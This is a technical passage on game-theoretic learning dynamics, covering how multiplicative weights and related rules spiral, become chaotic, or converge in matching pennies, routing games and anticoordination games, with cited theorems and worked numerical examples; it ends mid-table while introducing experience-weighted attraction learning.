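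Bailey and Piliouras proved a broader version in 2018, as they recall in *Fast and Furious Learning in Zero-Sum Games* (2019). In zero-sum games with a fully mixed equilibrium, discrete follow-the-regularized-leader moves away from the equilibrium and comes arbitrarily close to the boundary infinitely often. Yun Kuen Cheung independently proved the result for multiplicative weights, also in 2018.

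In matching pennies, we can work out how fast play approaches the boundary. Once the loops are large, each player is almost pure for most of a lap, so the other's log-odds move by 2η per round. If R is the largest log-odds on a lap, the lap takes about 2R/η rounds. Play moves outward only while one player's log-odds pass through zero. Elsewhere the divergences are nearly linear in the log-odds, so a step along the tangent barely changes their sum. Each of the four crossings per lap adds η to that sum, so R grows by 8η per lap.

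So R grows by a fixed amount per lap, while laps lengthen in proportion to R. After T rounds, R is about η√(8T). With η = 0.1 and 10,000 rounds, R is about 28, so at the extreme of a lap a player's log-odds reach about 28 and one action has a probability below one in a trillion. The player can still return to that action, because log-odds of 28 fall to zero in 140 rounds at 0.2 per round.

### Low regret on a widening spiral

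The same count of laps explains why two learners with a fixed step η can have vanishing average regret against each other, though not against every opponent. An opponent who alternates heads and tails can hold such a learner's average regret near η/2 forever. Bailey and Piliouras prove that this does not happen when two learners using gradient descent, their name for follow-the-regularized-leader with a quadratic penalty, play each other in a two-by-two zero-sum game with a mixed equilibrium. For any fixed step, total regret grows no faster than a constant times √T. That is the best rate available against arbitrary opponents, and the players reach it without shrinking the step or knowing T in advance. Their average strategies therefore converge to the exact equilibrium, whereas the general theory for fixed steps guarantees only an approximation with an error of order η.

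The proof relies on the instability. After finitely many rounds, at least one player is always playing a pure strategy. A player's regret can grow only in rounds when its own strategy changes. Each lap has a bounded number of these rounds, because the rest of the time the player's accumulated payoffs are far past the point where its strategy is cut off at 0 or 1. Each lap therefore adds a bounded amount of regret. The spiral moves outward by a fixed distance per lap and laps lengthen with distance, so T rounds contain only about √T laps, and regret is at most of order √T. An exact calculation for one game of matching pennies also gives regret of order √T, so no better bound is possible in general.

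The crossing calculation gives an estimate of regret in matching pennies. Each player accumulates about 2 units of regret per lap, and T rounds contain about √(T/8) laps, so regret is about √(T/2) for any small step size. This holds for both multiplicative weights and the quadratic rule. After 10,000 rounds, regret is roughly 70, while the worst-case bound for multiplicative weights with η = 0.1 is 507.

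Bailey and Piliouras expected their bounds to extend to other regularizers and larger zero-sum games, but they proved neither extension. Their guarantee also requires the opponent to be a learner. Otherwise, only the worst-case guarantee applies.

### Following areas instead of points

The spiral is a single path. To study predictability, Cheung and Piliouras track how the size of a patch of starting points changes in the plane of log-odds.

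In that plane, a small change in b moves a′ by ηm·y(1 − y) times as much, and a small change in a moves b′ by ηk·x(1 − x) times as much. One round therefore turns a tiny square into a parallelogram, and the determinant of the map gives the ratio of the two areas:

area factor = 1 − η²·mk·x(1 − x)·y(1 − y).

The factor exceeds 1 exactly when mk is negative, so in a cyclic game every patch grows in every round. Cheung and Piliouras's formula for general two-by-two games leaves out the denominators that turn exponentials of log-odds into x(1 − x) and y(1 − y), but the omission does not affect the sign or their conclusion. At the mixed equilibrium the factor equals 1 + ω², the square of the factor by which distance from the equilibrium grows each round.

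In a cyclic game, the map cannot fold the plane over itself, which would make areas a poor guide. If two points landed in the same place, their difference in a would have to cancel the effect of their difference in b, and their difference in b would have to cancel the effect of their difference in a. Because m and k have opposite signs, both conditions can hold only if the points are identical.

The expansion is strong near the middle and weak near the edges. In matching pennies with η = 0.1:

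| Point (x, y) | Area factor per round | Rounds to double at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5) | 1.01 | 70 |
| (0.5, 0.8) | 1.0064 | 109 |
| (0.9, 0.9) | 1.0013 | 535 |
| (0.99, 0.99) | 1.000016 | 44,000 |

If the area of a patch in the plane grows by some factor, the patch must stretch in at least one direction by at least the square root of that factor. Exponential growth of area therefore implies exponential growth of the distance between some pair of nearby points, which is Lyapunov chaos. For two-player zero-sum games, Cheung and Piliouras conclude that the Lyapunov time is at most of order 1/η², as long as the probability of every action stays at or above some fixed δ. The bound is also proportional to 1/δ².

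They also show that, with shrinking steps, if the sum of the squared steps grows fast enough compared with ln t, every neighborhood of starting points contains one from which play eventually gives some action a probability below δ. A step of c/√t qualifies if c is large enough, and the c they require grows as δ shrinks.

The standard way to make multiplicative weights no-regret is to multiply the total of all past payoffs by a step of c/√t in round t. As the step shrinks, all past payoffs count for less, which pulls both players towards the even mixture. Near the equilibrium of matching pennies, one round multiplies the squared distance from it by (t + c²)/(t + 1), so play spirals outwards if c is above 1 and inwards if c is below 1. The standard step 2√(ln K/t), adjusted for payoffs between −1 and 1, has c = √(ln 2) ≈ 0.83. With that step, the players approach the equilibrium, but their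 distance from it shrinks only like t^(−0.15), so playing a hundred times as many rounds only halves it.

### Unavoidability and extremism

In *Chaos, Extremism and Optimism* (2020), Cheung and Piliouras use the expansion of volume to show where play goes. They call a region of strategies uncontrollable if the rate of expansion stays above some positive number throughout it. If the step is small enough, play from a dense set of starting points in such a region must eventually leave it. They call this property unavoidability because, if the region is the set of acceptable outcomes, play cannot avoid the unacceptable ones.

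In the proof, the patch's volume grows exponentially while the patch stays in the region. But no accumulated payoff can change by more than the step size in one round, so the patch always fits in a box whose volume grows only polynomially with time. If the patch never left the region, its volume would eventually exceed the box's, which is impossible, so some point must leave.

In matching pennies, the region where x and y are both between 0.1 and 0.9 can serve as the box. It is a square in log-odds with area 19.3. With η = 0.1, every patch inside it grows by at least 0.13% per round. A patch of area 0.0001 would outgrow the square in about 9,400 rounds, so some of the patch's points must leave the square before then. The argument from H is stronger here, since it shows that every starting point except the equilibrium leaves. Cheung and Piliouras acknowledged in 2019 that volume results of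 this kind are weaker than the earlier divergence results. But the volume argument gives an explicit time limit and works whether or not the game has a fully mixed equilibrium.

Extremism is a stronger property. For almost all zero-sum games, Cheung and Piliouras prove that, from a dense set of starting points, play reaches a state in which both players put at least 1 − δ on a single action, and that it enters and leaves such states infinitely often. Unavoidability first forces one player close to a pure strategy. That player takes a long time to return, because the probability of a neglected action grows by a factor of at most e^(2η) per round. Meanwhile, the other player faces a nearly constant opponent and also concentrates on one action.

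The theorem covers matching pennies only for very small step sizes. For δ = 0.1, the paper's formula requires η below about 2 × 10⁻⁸. The spiral shows the same behavior at ordinary step sizes. Play stays near heads–heads until the column player switches, then near heads–tails until the row player switches, then moves on to tails–tails and tails–heads. With η = 0.1, a player's probability of heads takes about 46 rounds to rise from 0.01 to 0.99, however large the loop. After 10,000 rounds, a quarter of a lap lasts around 140 rounds, so both players are close to pure strategies most of the time.

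Rock-paper-scissors needs its own proof because the general theorem requires m to be nonzero in every two-by-two block of the payoff matrix. Paper earns exactly 1 more than rock against both rock and paper, so m is 0 in the rock-paper block. In the published simulation with a step of 0.005, each player put a probability of at least 0.995 on a single action during 22 separate periods of about 350 rounds, all within one stretch of 30,000 rounds.

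### How common expansion is

A randomly drawn game is almost never exactly zero-sum, but Cheung and Tao (2021), in *Chaos of Learning Beyond Zero-sum and Coordination via Game Decompositions*, show that expansion does not require an exactly zero-sum game. They split any two-player game with payoff matrices A and B into a zero-sum part, in which the row player receives (A − B)/2 and the column player receives the negative of it, and a coordination part, in which both receive (A + B)/2. The leading term of the volume change is the sum of the terms for the two parts. The zero-sum part always contributes expansion, and the coordination part always contributes contraction.

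To compare the zero-sum and coordination parts, we use the two-by-two blocks formed by any two rows and two columns. For each part, we compute the sum of the block's diagonal entries minus the other two entries, as in the formula for m. To leading order, volume never shrinks at any point if and only if, in every block, this number is at least as large in absolute value for the zero-sum part as for the coordination part. A two-by-two game has one block, and the two numbers are (m − k)/2 and (m + k)/2. The condition is therefore |m − k| ≥ |m + k|, which is equivalent to mk ≤ 0 and agrees with the area formula.

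A game that satisfies the inequalities strictly still satisfies them after a small change in its payoffs. The expanding games therefore have positive measure, and a random game has a positive probability of being one. Cheung and Tao take this as evidence that chaos is a substantial issue for learning in games. In their simulation of a matching-pennies-like game with a small coordination part and a step size of 0.02, a small square of starting points around the equilibrium turns and spreads out, as the theory predicts.

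If all eight payoffs of a two-by-two game are independent draws from one continuous distribution, mk is negative, and the game therefore expanding, with probability 1/2. Cyclic games make up only 1/8 of all games drawn this way. The other 3/8 have a dominant action, and in those games multiplicative weights converges to the single pure equilibrium. Areas still grow in log-odds, even though the strategies of all the points in the patch converge to the same corner. Learning therefore settles down in three quarters of the expanding two-by-two games, which weakens the conclusion.

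### What expansion of payoffs means for visible play

The main objection to calling these systems chaotic is that the expansion happens in the accumulated payoffs, which no player observes directly. The strategies themselves drift towards the edges of the square, where large differences in log-odds are tiny differences in probability.

Cheung and Piliouras raise part of this themselves. They write that volume is not an ideal benchmark and that what matters is the set's diameter, the largest distance between two of its points. They give examples in which a set becomes long and thin, so that its volume shrinks while its diameter grows. Contraction therefore does not prove stability. A set can also grow in volume while the matching strategies converge to one pure pair. For example, the square in log-odds where a and b both run from z to 2z has area z², but at z = 10 all its strategies put a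 probability of more than 0.9999 on the first action. They can infer a visible spread of strategies from volume only if some point in the set still gives reasonable probability to every action of at least one player.

Their theorems guarantee exponential growth only while play stays away from the edges, and in cyclic games it does not. In matching pennies, the expansion per round is 16η² · x(1 − x) · y(1 − y), which falls in every round, and the total over the whole spiral is finite. With small steps, a tiny patch around (0.5, 0.8) grows to only about 3.4 times its original size, no matter how long play continues or how small the steps are. Distances within the patch keep growing because outer laps take longer than inner ones, but they grow like √T, not exponentially. The expansion continues at its full rate only at the equilibrium itself.

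Cheung and Tao's formal definition includes the same restriction explicitly, requiring exponential separation only until the patch leaves a given region. They note in a footnote that some systems with simple exact solutions, such as a quantity that grows at a rate equal to itself, also count as Lyapunov chaotic under this definition, which may not match what many people mean by chaos. They defend the term for nonlinear systems, most of which have no such solutions. In two-by-two cyclic games, though, the small-step spiral is regular enough that the calculations above can predict its laps and their lengths. Expansion near the equilibrium still causes problems in simulations of these rules, because rounding errors there grow until they determine when the path leaves the center and in which direction.

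### Players who see only actions

So far the players have observed each other's exact probabilities, but in a real game of matching pennies each player sees only the side of the coin the other shows. Row's log-odds rise by 2η if column shows heads and fall by 2η if column shows tails. Players who start at the equilibrium would stay there if they observed exact probabilities, but when they observe coins, their log-odds begin a random walk. With η = 0.1, chance alone typically moves each player's log-odds by about 2 within 100 rounds, which turns a probability of 0.5 into 0.88 or 0.12.

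Bailey, Nagarajan and Piliouras (2021), in *Stochastic Multiplicative Weights Updates in Zero-Sum Games*, prove that this random play also ends up at the edges. They assume a fixed step and that each player learns what both of its actions would have earned against the action the opponent took. If the game has a fully mixed equilibrium with rational probabilities, the share of rounds spent in any closed region in the interior of the strategy space tends to zero with probability 1. Once play leaves such a region, the expected time until it returns is infinite. For two-player games, they also show that in the long run both players spend almost all their time close to pure strategies. The averages still approach an approximate equilibrium.

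A fixed step is not strictly no-regret, which leaves open whether a properly shrinking step would settle. Muthukumar, Phade and Sahai (2020), in *On the Impossibility of Convergence of Mixed Strategies with Optimal No-Regret Learning*, show that it would not, for a wide class of rules and for every cyclic two-by-two game, zero-sum or not. They make three assumptions about both players:

- Total regret grows no faster than order √t against any opponent, the best possible rate.
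- The rule is mean-based, so a player's strategy in round t depends only on t and on how often the opponent has played each action so far.
- The rule is monotonic. In any given round, a higher count of one opposing action always moves the strategy in the same direction or leaves it alone, though the direction may differ between rounds.

Under these assumptions, the two players' mixed strategies cannot converge to the equilibrium with probability 1.

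Suppose that in matching pennies the column player tosses a fair coin for a long time and then shows heads s times in a row. Row's expected payoff against the fair coin is 0 whatever it plays. In the final stretch, always playing heads would earn row s, while playing heads with probability near 1/2 would earn about 0. A rule that caps regret at a constant times √t must therefore move row well away from 1/2 once s is a large enough multiple of √t. But a fair coin produces an excess of heads of order √t by luck alone, and a mean-based rule reacts to that excess as it would to a deliberate run.

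When row uses multiplicative weights with the standard step 0.83/√t, its total advantage from heads after t fair tosses has a standard deviation of 2√t, so its log-odds have a standard deviation of about 1.67. Its probability of heads therefore lies outside the range from 0.16 to 0.84 about a third of the time, whether t is one hundred or one million. If row saw column's exact probability of 1/2 instead of the tosses, its total would not change, and the shrinking step would bring its probability of heads to 1/2.

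In that example, column is already at equilibrium. When both players learn, each player's actions depend on the other's past actions, so the tosses are no longer independent. Muthukumar and colleagues argue by contradiction. If column's strategy converged to the equilibrium, its actions would eventually be random enough for a version of the central limit theorem to apply, and the same fluctuations would keep row from converging.

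The proof extends to rules that are only approximately mean-based, including optimistic updates and some rules that adapt their step to the data. The authors conjecture that the monotonic assumption is unnecessary and give partial evidence. The assumption about the regret rate does matter, however. If row's step shrinks like t^(−0.6), its worst-case regret grows like T^0.6, which is still sublinear. Against a column player at equilibrium, the standard deviation of row's log-odds is then 2t^(−0.1), which tends to zero but is still 0.5 after a million rounds.

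## Two roads and many drivers: chaos from a one-line learning rule

In matching pennies the players want opposite things, and multiplicative weights spirals away from the equilibrium at every step size. Drivers choosing between two roads all want the emptier one, and continuous-time replicator dynamics takes them to the equilibrium from any start where both roads have some traffic. If they instead update in separate rounds, they still reach it when they react mildly to delays. If they react strongly, the whole population overshoots, and traffic can alternate between the roads, repeat longer cycles or become chaotic.

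### The game and the map

Chotibut, Falniowski and colleagues (2020) analyze this game in *The route to chaos in routing games*. A population of size N, so large that no single driver affects the traffic, chooses between two roads every day. If a share x takes road 1, a trip costs αNx on road 1 and βN(1 − x) on road 2. The constants α and β measure how quickly each road's cost rises with traffic, scaled so that α + β = 1. The costs are equal when x = β, so the equilibrium share x* is β.

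Every driver uses multiplicative weights with the same step size η and the same starting strategy, so x is both a driver's probability of taking road 1 and the share of traffic on it. Costs count as negative payoffs. Road 1's advantage is therefore βN(1 − x) − αNx = −N(x − x*), and with L = ηN the log-odds change by

ln(x′/(1 − x′)) = ln(x/(1 − x)) − L(x − x*).

Converted back to probabilities, the rule fits on one line:

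x′ = x / (x + (1 − x)·e^(L(x − x*))).

L combines the step size and the population size. Doubling the number of drivers doubles the delays, so drivers with a fixed step size respond twice as strongly.

### When the equilibrium stops attracting

Near the equilibrium, x changes by x*(1 − x*) times the change in log-odds, so one day multiplies the distance from the equilibrium by

1 − L·x*(1 − x*).

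If L·x*(1 − x*) is below 1, traffic approaches the equilibrium from one side. Between 1 and 2, it overshoots every day, but by less each time. Above 2, traffic near the equilibrium moves away from it, because each overshoot is larger than the last. Chotibut and colleagues prove that at or below 2, every path that starts strictly between 0 and 1 converges to the equilibrium.

At the equilibrium, each driver's travel time is αNx* = Nαβ, and L·x*(1 − x*) is η times that travel time. If one road turns out slower than the other by this same amount of time, a driver exactly at the threshold multiplies its odds of taking the faster road by e², or about 7.4. Drivers settle if they respond less strongly than this, but not if they respond more strongly.

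Chotibut and colleagues defend large steps by citing laboratory experiments. A standard behavioral model that includes multiplicative weights as a special case fits some of these experiments best with a payoff sensitivity far above 1, such as 6.8 in one game. But that number multiplies payoffs in the experiment's own units, so we can't use it to tell whether commuters would be above or below the threshold.

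With two equal roads, x* = 1/2 and the threshold is L = 8. Start with 60% of drivers on road 1. At L = 6 the share goes to 0.45, 0.52 and 0.49, and converges to 1/2. At L = 10 it goes to 0.36, 0.70, 0.24 and 0.81, and ends up alternating between 0.855 and 0.145. Chotibut and colleagues prove that when the roads are equal, for every L above 8, a single two-day cycle attracts all starting points except a countable set that lands exactly on 1/2. The cycle widens as L grows. At L = 20, more than 99% of drivers take one road, and the next day more than 99% take the other.

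Unequal roads bring further changes. Take x* = 7/30, so that road 1 should carry about 23% of the traffic.

| L | Share on road 1 in the long run |
|---|---|
| below 11.2 | 0.233 every day |
| 13 | 0.389, 0.078, repeating |
| 15 | 0.465, 0.026, 0.375, 0.067, repeating |

The two-day cycle appears at L = 11.2 and stays attracting until about 14.6, where a four-day cycle replaces it. An eight-day cycle replaces that one near 15.6, and further doublings follow at ever shorter intervals of L. This is period doubling, the route to chaos that the physicist Mitchell Feigenbaum found in many one-dimensional maps.

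The values of L at which the dynamics change depend on how unequal the roads are. At x* = 0.45, where the roads are nearly equal, the first period doubling occurs at about L = 8.1, the second not until near 25, and an orbit of period three appears near 55.

### An orbit of period three

To prove Li–Yorke chaos, Steier (2026) gives an explicit orbit of period three in *Ergodic Deviation-Robust Equilibrium under Mirror Descent Learning in Finite Games*. His second road has a fixed cost, but only the cost difference matters to the drivers, so the map is the same. With L = 21 and x* = 7/30:

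| Day | Share on road 1 | Log-odds | Change, 21 × (7/30 − x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.000198 | −8.5281 | +4.8958 |
| 2 | 0.025774 | −3.6323 | +4.3588 |
| 3 | 0.674029 | 0.7265 | −9.2546 |
| 4 | 0.000198 | −8.5281 | |

Road 1 is almost empty for two days while its appeal builds. Then two thirds of the drivers arrive at once, and the resulting jam empties it again. Steier also confirmed the orbit with interval arithmetic, which tracks the largest possible error at each step, so rounding is not a concern. He finds such an orbit for every L from 19.2 to 22.8.

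The three points x₁ < x₂ < x₃ bound two intervals, a left one from x₁ to x₂ and a right one from x₂ to x₃. The map is continuous and sends the ends of the left interval to x₂ and x₃, so the image of that interval covers the right one. The ends of the right interval go to x₃ and x₁, so its image covers both intervals. So for any sequence of lefts and rights in which a right follows every left, some path visits the intervals in that order.

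A schedule of one left and n − 1 rights, repeated forever, yields an orbit of period n. Uncountably many other schedules never repeat. Some pairs of these agree for longer and longer stretches but keep differing in between, so their paths repeatedly draw together and separate. Li and Yorke's 1975 theorem makes this argument rigorous. Chotibut and colleagues prove that whenever the roads are unequal, a large enough L produces an orbit of period three, and therefore chaos.

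The theorem does not imply that a typical path is irregular. The three-day orbit repels nearby paths, since a small deviation from it is multiplied by about −1.7 every three days. Still, a path that starts close to the orbit stays near it and keeps its rhythm, with 59% to 71% of drivers on road 1 every third day, fewer than 0.1% the next day, and 1% to 10% the day after that. In simulations at a slightly higher L of 24, Steier estimates that small differences between paths grow by a factor of about 1.6 per day, which is Lyapunov chaos.

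Gradient rules can produce chaos too, and one example from Piliouras and colleagues is simple enough to check by hand. Road 2 always costs 2/3. Road 1 costs (2/3)x while x is at most 0.7, and 5x − 91/30 beyond that, where it clogs quickly. The costs are equal at x = 0.74. With a step size of 1, drivers subtract the cost difference from x directly:

- At x = 0.1, road 1 is cheaper by 0.6, so x rises to 0.7.
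- At x = 0.7, road 1 is cheaper by 0.2, so x rises to 0.9.
- At x = 0.9, road 1 is dearer by 0.8, so x falls back to 0.1.

This orbit also has period three. The share never reaches 0 or 1, so the cutoffs never apply, and follow-the-regularized-leader with a quadratic penalty behaves identically.

### Average flow is still the equilibrium flow

However irregular the traffic, the average share on road 1 converges to x*. Each day's change in log-odds is −L(x − x*), so after T days

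average of (x − x*) = (starting log-odds − final log-odds) / (L·T).

The average share approaches x* because the log-odds stay bounded. Let c be the log-odds of x*. Below c, the log-odds rise by at most L·x* in a day, and above c they fall by at most L(1 − x*). A path that starts between c − L(1 − x*) and c + L·x* therefore never leaves that range, and a path that starts outside it moves towards it. The range has width L, so for paths inside it the average share after T days is within 1/T of x*. After 100 days the average is off by at most 0.01, even if the path is chaotic. Over every periodic orbit, the average is exactly x*. In the three-day orbit, for example, the shares add up to 0.7, so their average is x* = 7/30.

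The proof requires costs that are linear in traffic. With curved costs, the two roads still have the same average cost over time, but the average flow can differ from the equilibrium. In the gradient example, the three cost differences (−0.6, −0.2 and 0.8) add up to zero, but the average share is 0.567 and the equilibrium share is 0.74.

### What the drivers pay

The total cost of all trips, which economists call the social cost, is N²(αx² + β(1 − x)²). Since α = 1 − β and x* = β, this equals N²((x − x*)² + x*(1 − x*)). Its minimum is at the equilibrium, and therefore

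average social cost / equilibrium social cost = 1 + (mean squared deviation from x*) / (x*(1 − x*)).

Because the flow averages x*, a driver who always took the same road would have an average cost of Nαβ, whichever road it was. The learners' average cost is higher by N times the mean squared deviation of the flow from x*, so this is their average regret, as Chotibut and colleagues prove. As a percentage of the equilibrium cost, it equals the excess social cost.

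With equal roads and L = 10, the squared deviation is 0.355² ≈ 0.126, so the cost is 50% higher than at equilibrium. The drivers' regret of 0.126N is within the fixed-step regret bound, which here allows up to 0.31N, more than the equilibrium cost of N/4. With x* = 7/30, the excess cost is 14% on the two-day cycle at L = 13, 20% on the four-day cycle at L = 15 and 54% on the three-day orbit at L = 21. At L = 21, the traffic share eventually stays between 0.000006 and 0.712 from any starting point. Because its average is also fixed, the excess cost can be at most 62%.

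Economists measure the harm of selfish choices by the price of anarchy, the cost of the worst equilibrium divided by the lowest possible cost. In this game it is 1, because the equilibrium is optimal. With two equal roads and a finite number N of drivers it is 1 + 1/N, so the worst equilibrium approaches the optimum as the population grows. But a larger population also raises L. Once L is large enough, nearly all drivers crowd onto one road each day, and the average cost approaches its worst possible value, twice the optimum.

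The loss is much worse when delays rise more steeply with traffic. Piliouras and colleagues study two equal roads on which the cost of a trip grows as traffic to the power p. Drivers settle at the equilibrium only if η times the equilibrium trip cost is below 2/p, a threshold that falls as p rises. Above it, almost every path approaches a two-day cycle. As responses grow stronger, the average cost approaches 2^p times the optimum, because putting all the traffic on one road instead of half makes every trip 2^p times as costly. By contrast, the price of anarchy in routing games with such costs grows only in proportion to p/ln p.

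A small enough step avoids all this. Piliouras and colleagues object that choosing it requires each driver to know the size of the population and the exponent p. A driver doesn't need the population size if it judges delays relative to its usual trip instead of in minutes, because η times the trip cost then stays constant as the population grows. The exponent still matters, and a driver has no easy way of knowing it.

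### Statistics of a chaotic road

Because the mean squared deviation determines both cost and regret, it is useful to know how often traffic visits each level in the long run. Bielawski and colleagues describe these frequencies with natural invariant measures. Such a measure is a long-run histogram of x shared by typical starting points in some region. It can consist of a few spikes, when a cycle attracts the paths, or spread over whole intervals, when the paths remain chaotic.

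When L is above 4, the map has two turning points, where it switches between rising and falling. Because of a technical property of the map's curvature, every attracting cycle attracts at least one of these points. The map therefore has at most two attracting cycles, and following the two turning points will find them.

In one of the paper's cases, with L = 26 and x* = 0.3868, the two turning points lead to different cycles. The lower one, at 0.040, leads to a four-day cycle of about 0.045, 0.997, 0.00004 and 0.505. The upper one, at 0.960, leads to a six-day cycle of about 0.956, 0.00001, 0.159, 0.986, 0.00001 and 0.220. Both cycles average 0.3868, as they must, but their spreads differ. By the formula above, average travel time is 69% higher than at the equilibrium on the four-day cycle and 75% higher on the six-day cycle. The road network and the learning rule are the same in both, so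 which cycle the drivers settle into depends only on the first day's traffic.

For nearby values of x*, one of the two patterns stays periodic while the other becomes chaotic, so depending on the first day, traffic either settles into a repeating cycle or stays irregular forever. Both patterns are chaotic at some values of L between 27 and 27.01. At about L = 31.05 and x* = 0.3749, there is a single chaotic pattern and no attracting cycle. Bielawski and colleagues found these cases partly by numerical search, because tiny differences in the parameters can change the kind of behavior.

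Typical traffic can become regular again when drivers respond very strongly. If x* is a fraction k/n in lowest terms, then for large enough L a cycle of n days attracts almost every starting point. Nearly all drivers are then on one road on most days. The log-odds divided by L rise by about x* on a day when road 1 is nearly empty and fall by about 1 − x* on a day when it is nearly full. These changes differ by 1, so if a change of 1 is a full turn of a clock hand, each day moves the hand forward by about x* of a turn, and after n days it is back where it started. At x* = 1/3, road 1 is nearly full every third day and nearly empty on the other two. The same map is also Li–Yorke chaotic, but a starting point picked at random almost never leads to chaotic behavior.

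### The same map with two players

The traffic map also arises in a symmetric anticoordination game with two players, each choosing A or B. If they choose the same action, both get 0. If they differ, the one who chose A gets 7 and the one who chose B gets 23. Then m = k = −30 and x* = y* = 7/30. If both players start with the same strategy, their strategies stay identical, and their common x follows the traffic map with L = 30η. With η = 0.7, L is 21, and the players can follow the three-day orbit, so chaos is possible with only two players and two actions each.

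In 2017, Palaiopanos, Panageas and Piliouras gave the first formal proof of Li–Yorke chaos under multiplicative weights, for a single game of this kind. Chotibut and colleagues later extended the result to all two-player congestion games with two routes. Their reduction to one dimension relies on both players starting with the same mixed strategy.

Identical starts are fragile. Let a and b be the two players' log-odds. Subtracting one update from the other gives

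a′ − b′ = (a − b) + L(x − y).

Since x − y has the same sign as a − b, the gap between the players grows in every round at every step size. Play therefore moves away from the line of identical strategies, even when the equilibrium attracts play that stays on the line. Near the equilibrium, one round multiplies the gap by 1 + L·x*(1 − x*). Along the three-day orbit, the gap grows 8.6-fold every three rounds, so a difference of one part in a trillion becomes large in about 40 rounds.

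Once one player is above x* and the other below it, the first keeps moving up and the second keeps moving down until they reach a pure equilibrium. If both are on the same side, a round in which exactly one of them crosses x* puts them on opposite sides. Wang and colleagues prove that there can be only finitely many rounds in which neither or both cross. Players who start at different points in an anticoordination game therefore end at a pure equilibrium for any step size.

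Across symmetric two-by-two games, their convergence theorem needs a limit on the step in only two situations:

| Symmetric game | Start | Outcome | Limit on the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dominant action | any | the pure equilibrium | none |
| Anticoordination | nonidentical | a pure equilibrium | none |
| Anticoordination | identical | the mixed equilibrium | L below 8 |
| Coordination | same side of x* | a pure equilibrium | none |
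| Coordination | opposite sides of x* | a pure or the mixed equilibrium | L below 8 |

L is η times the absolute value of the interaction coefficient. For identical starts in an anticoordination game, the exact threshold is 2/(x*(1 − x*)). This equals 8 at x* = 1/2 and is higher otherwise, so the limit of 8 is sufficient but not always necessary. In a coordination game with x* = 1/2, relabeling one player's actions turns starts at x and 1 − x into identical starts in an anticoordination game, so play from those starts oscillates in the same way when L is above 8.

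The pure equilibria can be asymmetric. In an application by Wang and colleagues, two identical banks choose between lending widely at a high interest rate and lending selectively at a low one. Depending on the customers, the banks can end up with opposite policies.

Learning in matching pennies therefore fails at every step size, whereas in symmetric anticoordination games it fails only when the step is large and the players are perfectly matched. The area formula also shows this difference. When mk is positive, one round multiplies areas near the equilibrium by 1 − (L·x*(1 − x*))², so small steps shrink areas. Large steps make this factor negative, which means the map folds the plane over.

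### Mixed populations

The traffic model does not share this fragility. A single driver has no effect on the road, so all drivers face the same costs, and each day adds the same amount to everyone's log-odds. Gaps between drivers therefore neither grow nor shrink. If drivers start with different strategies, the threshold condition becomes

L·(x*(1 − x*) − V) < 2,

where V is the variance of the drivers' individual probabilities when the average is x*. Variety makes the crowd steadier because drivers who are already nearly certain of their road barely respond to delays. With equal roads and half the drivers at 0.88 and half at 0.12, V is about 0.145 and the threshold rises from L = 8 to about 19. But it does not disappear unless every driver is committed to one road.

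Populations still become Li–Yorke chaotic when they are made up of groups with different learning rates and starting strategies, according to Bielawski, Piliouras and their co-authors in *Heterogeneity, reinforcement learning, and chaos in population games* (2025).

### Other discretizations and step rules

Replicator dynamics converges in the traffic game. Several rules that update in separate rounds approach it as their steps shrink, but they behave differently when the steps are large. *On the Discrete-Time Origins of the Replicator Dynamics* (Falniowski and Mertikopoulos, 2025) compares three of these rules in the anticoordination game above, with general payoffs γA and γB scaled so that γA + γB = 1, and a population in which random pairs meet. The step size δ plays the role of L.

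In the biological rule, each type's numbers grow by a factor of 1 + δ times its payoff. This rule converges to the equilibrium for every δ. Each round multiplies a small deviation by 1/(1 + δγAγB), which lies between 0 and 1, so the deviation shrinks without overshooting. This happens because payoffs are positive and the rule divides by the population's average growth, which rises with δ, so the relative change stays limited however large δ becomes.

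In the imitation rule, each person compares payoffs with another person chosen at random and copies that person's action with a probability proportional to the payoff difference. The equilibrium loses stability at the same threshold as under multiplicative weights, but δ also has an upper limit, beyond which the shares would leave the range from 0 to 1. If x* is below 1/3 or above 2/3, δ reaches that limit before the equilibrium becomes unstable, so the shares always converge. If x* lies between about 0.444 and 0.556, values of δ close to the limit produce Li–Yorke chaos.

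Multiplicative weights is the least stable of the three rules, since a large enough step makes it chaotic whenever γA and γB differ. But another rule can become chaotic at a smaller step. At x* = 0.45, multiplicative weights and the imitation rule both become unstable at a step of about 8.1. The imitation rule then reaches its second period doubling near 10.5 and period three near 12.5, while multiplicative weights reaches them at about 25 and 55.

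The chaos result also holds for other members of the follow-the-regularized-leader family. Falniowski and Mertikopoulos cite an extension to steep regularizers, whose penalty rises so sharply near 0 and 1 that strategies never reach either value. These include the entropy penalty but not the quadratic penalty, which the gradient example covers. Forgetting part of the past payoffs, however, can stabilize the traffic game.

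A step that shrinks to zero also restores convergence, but this can take a long time. If L falls as 1/√t from 1,000 with x* = 7/30, L takes about 8,000 days to drop below the threshold of 11.2. Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, Flokas and Piliouras (2023) ask in *Chaos Persists in Large-Scale Multi-Agent Learning Despite Adaptive Learning Rates* whether steps that adapt without vanishing would do better. In their model, drivers keep a running average of the cost difference between the roads, weighted by the step sizes. They take small steps when one road has clearly been better and large steps when the roads have been about equally good.

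The system can still become chaotic under this adaptation. The weighted average of the cost differences is, up to sign, the total change in log-odds divided by the number of days. The log-odds stay bounded, so the average tends to zero and the drivers conclude that the roads are equally costly. Their step therefore approaches the largest value the rule allows. If that value is high enough, the system is Li–Yorke chaotic. The proof cannot use the period-three theorem because the map changes from day to day. It assigns a different starting point to every infinite sequence of zeros and ones, so that when two sequences keep agreeing and disagreeing, the corresponding paths keep coming together and separating.

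## All two-by-two games under a learner that forgets

Most of the learners so far give a payoff from the first round as much weight in their log-odds as one from the latest round. If learners gradually forget old payoffs instead, play in matching pennies can settle at the equilibrium, while play in some other cyclic games appears to become chaotic.

### Experience-weighted attraction

Camerer and Ho (1999), in *Experience-weighted Attraction Learning in Normal Form Games*, proposed a learning rule that allows for forgetting and fitted it to three sets of experimental data. In their rule, a player keeps a score for each action, called its attraction, and a count N of accumulated experience. After each round the player updates both:

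N′ = (1 − α)(1 − c)·N + 1

Q′ = ((1 − α)·N·Q + w·payoff) / N′.

Here Q is the attraction of one action, and the payoff is what that action earned, or would have earned, against the opponent's move. The weight w is 1 for the action the player took and δ for the other. The memory loss α is the fraction of the old attraction that the player forgets each round. When the parameter c (κ in some papers) is 1, N is always 1 and attractions are running totals of payoffs, while at c = 0 they are weighted averages of past payoffs. The player chooses each action with probability proportional to e^(βQ), where β measures how strongly attractions affect choices.

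Several familiar rules are special cases:

| Rule | α | c | δ | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
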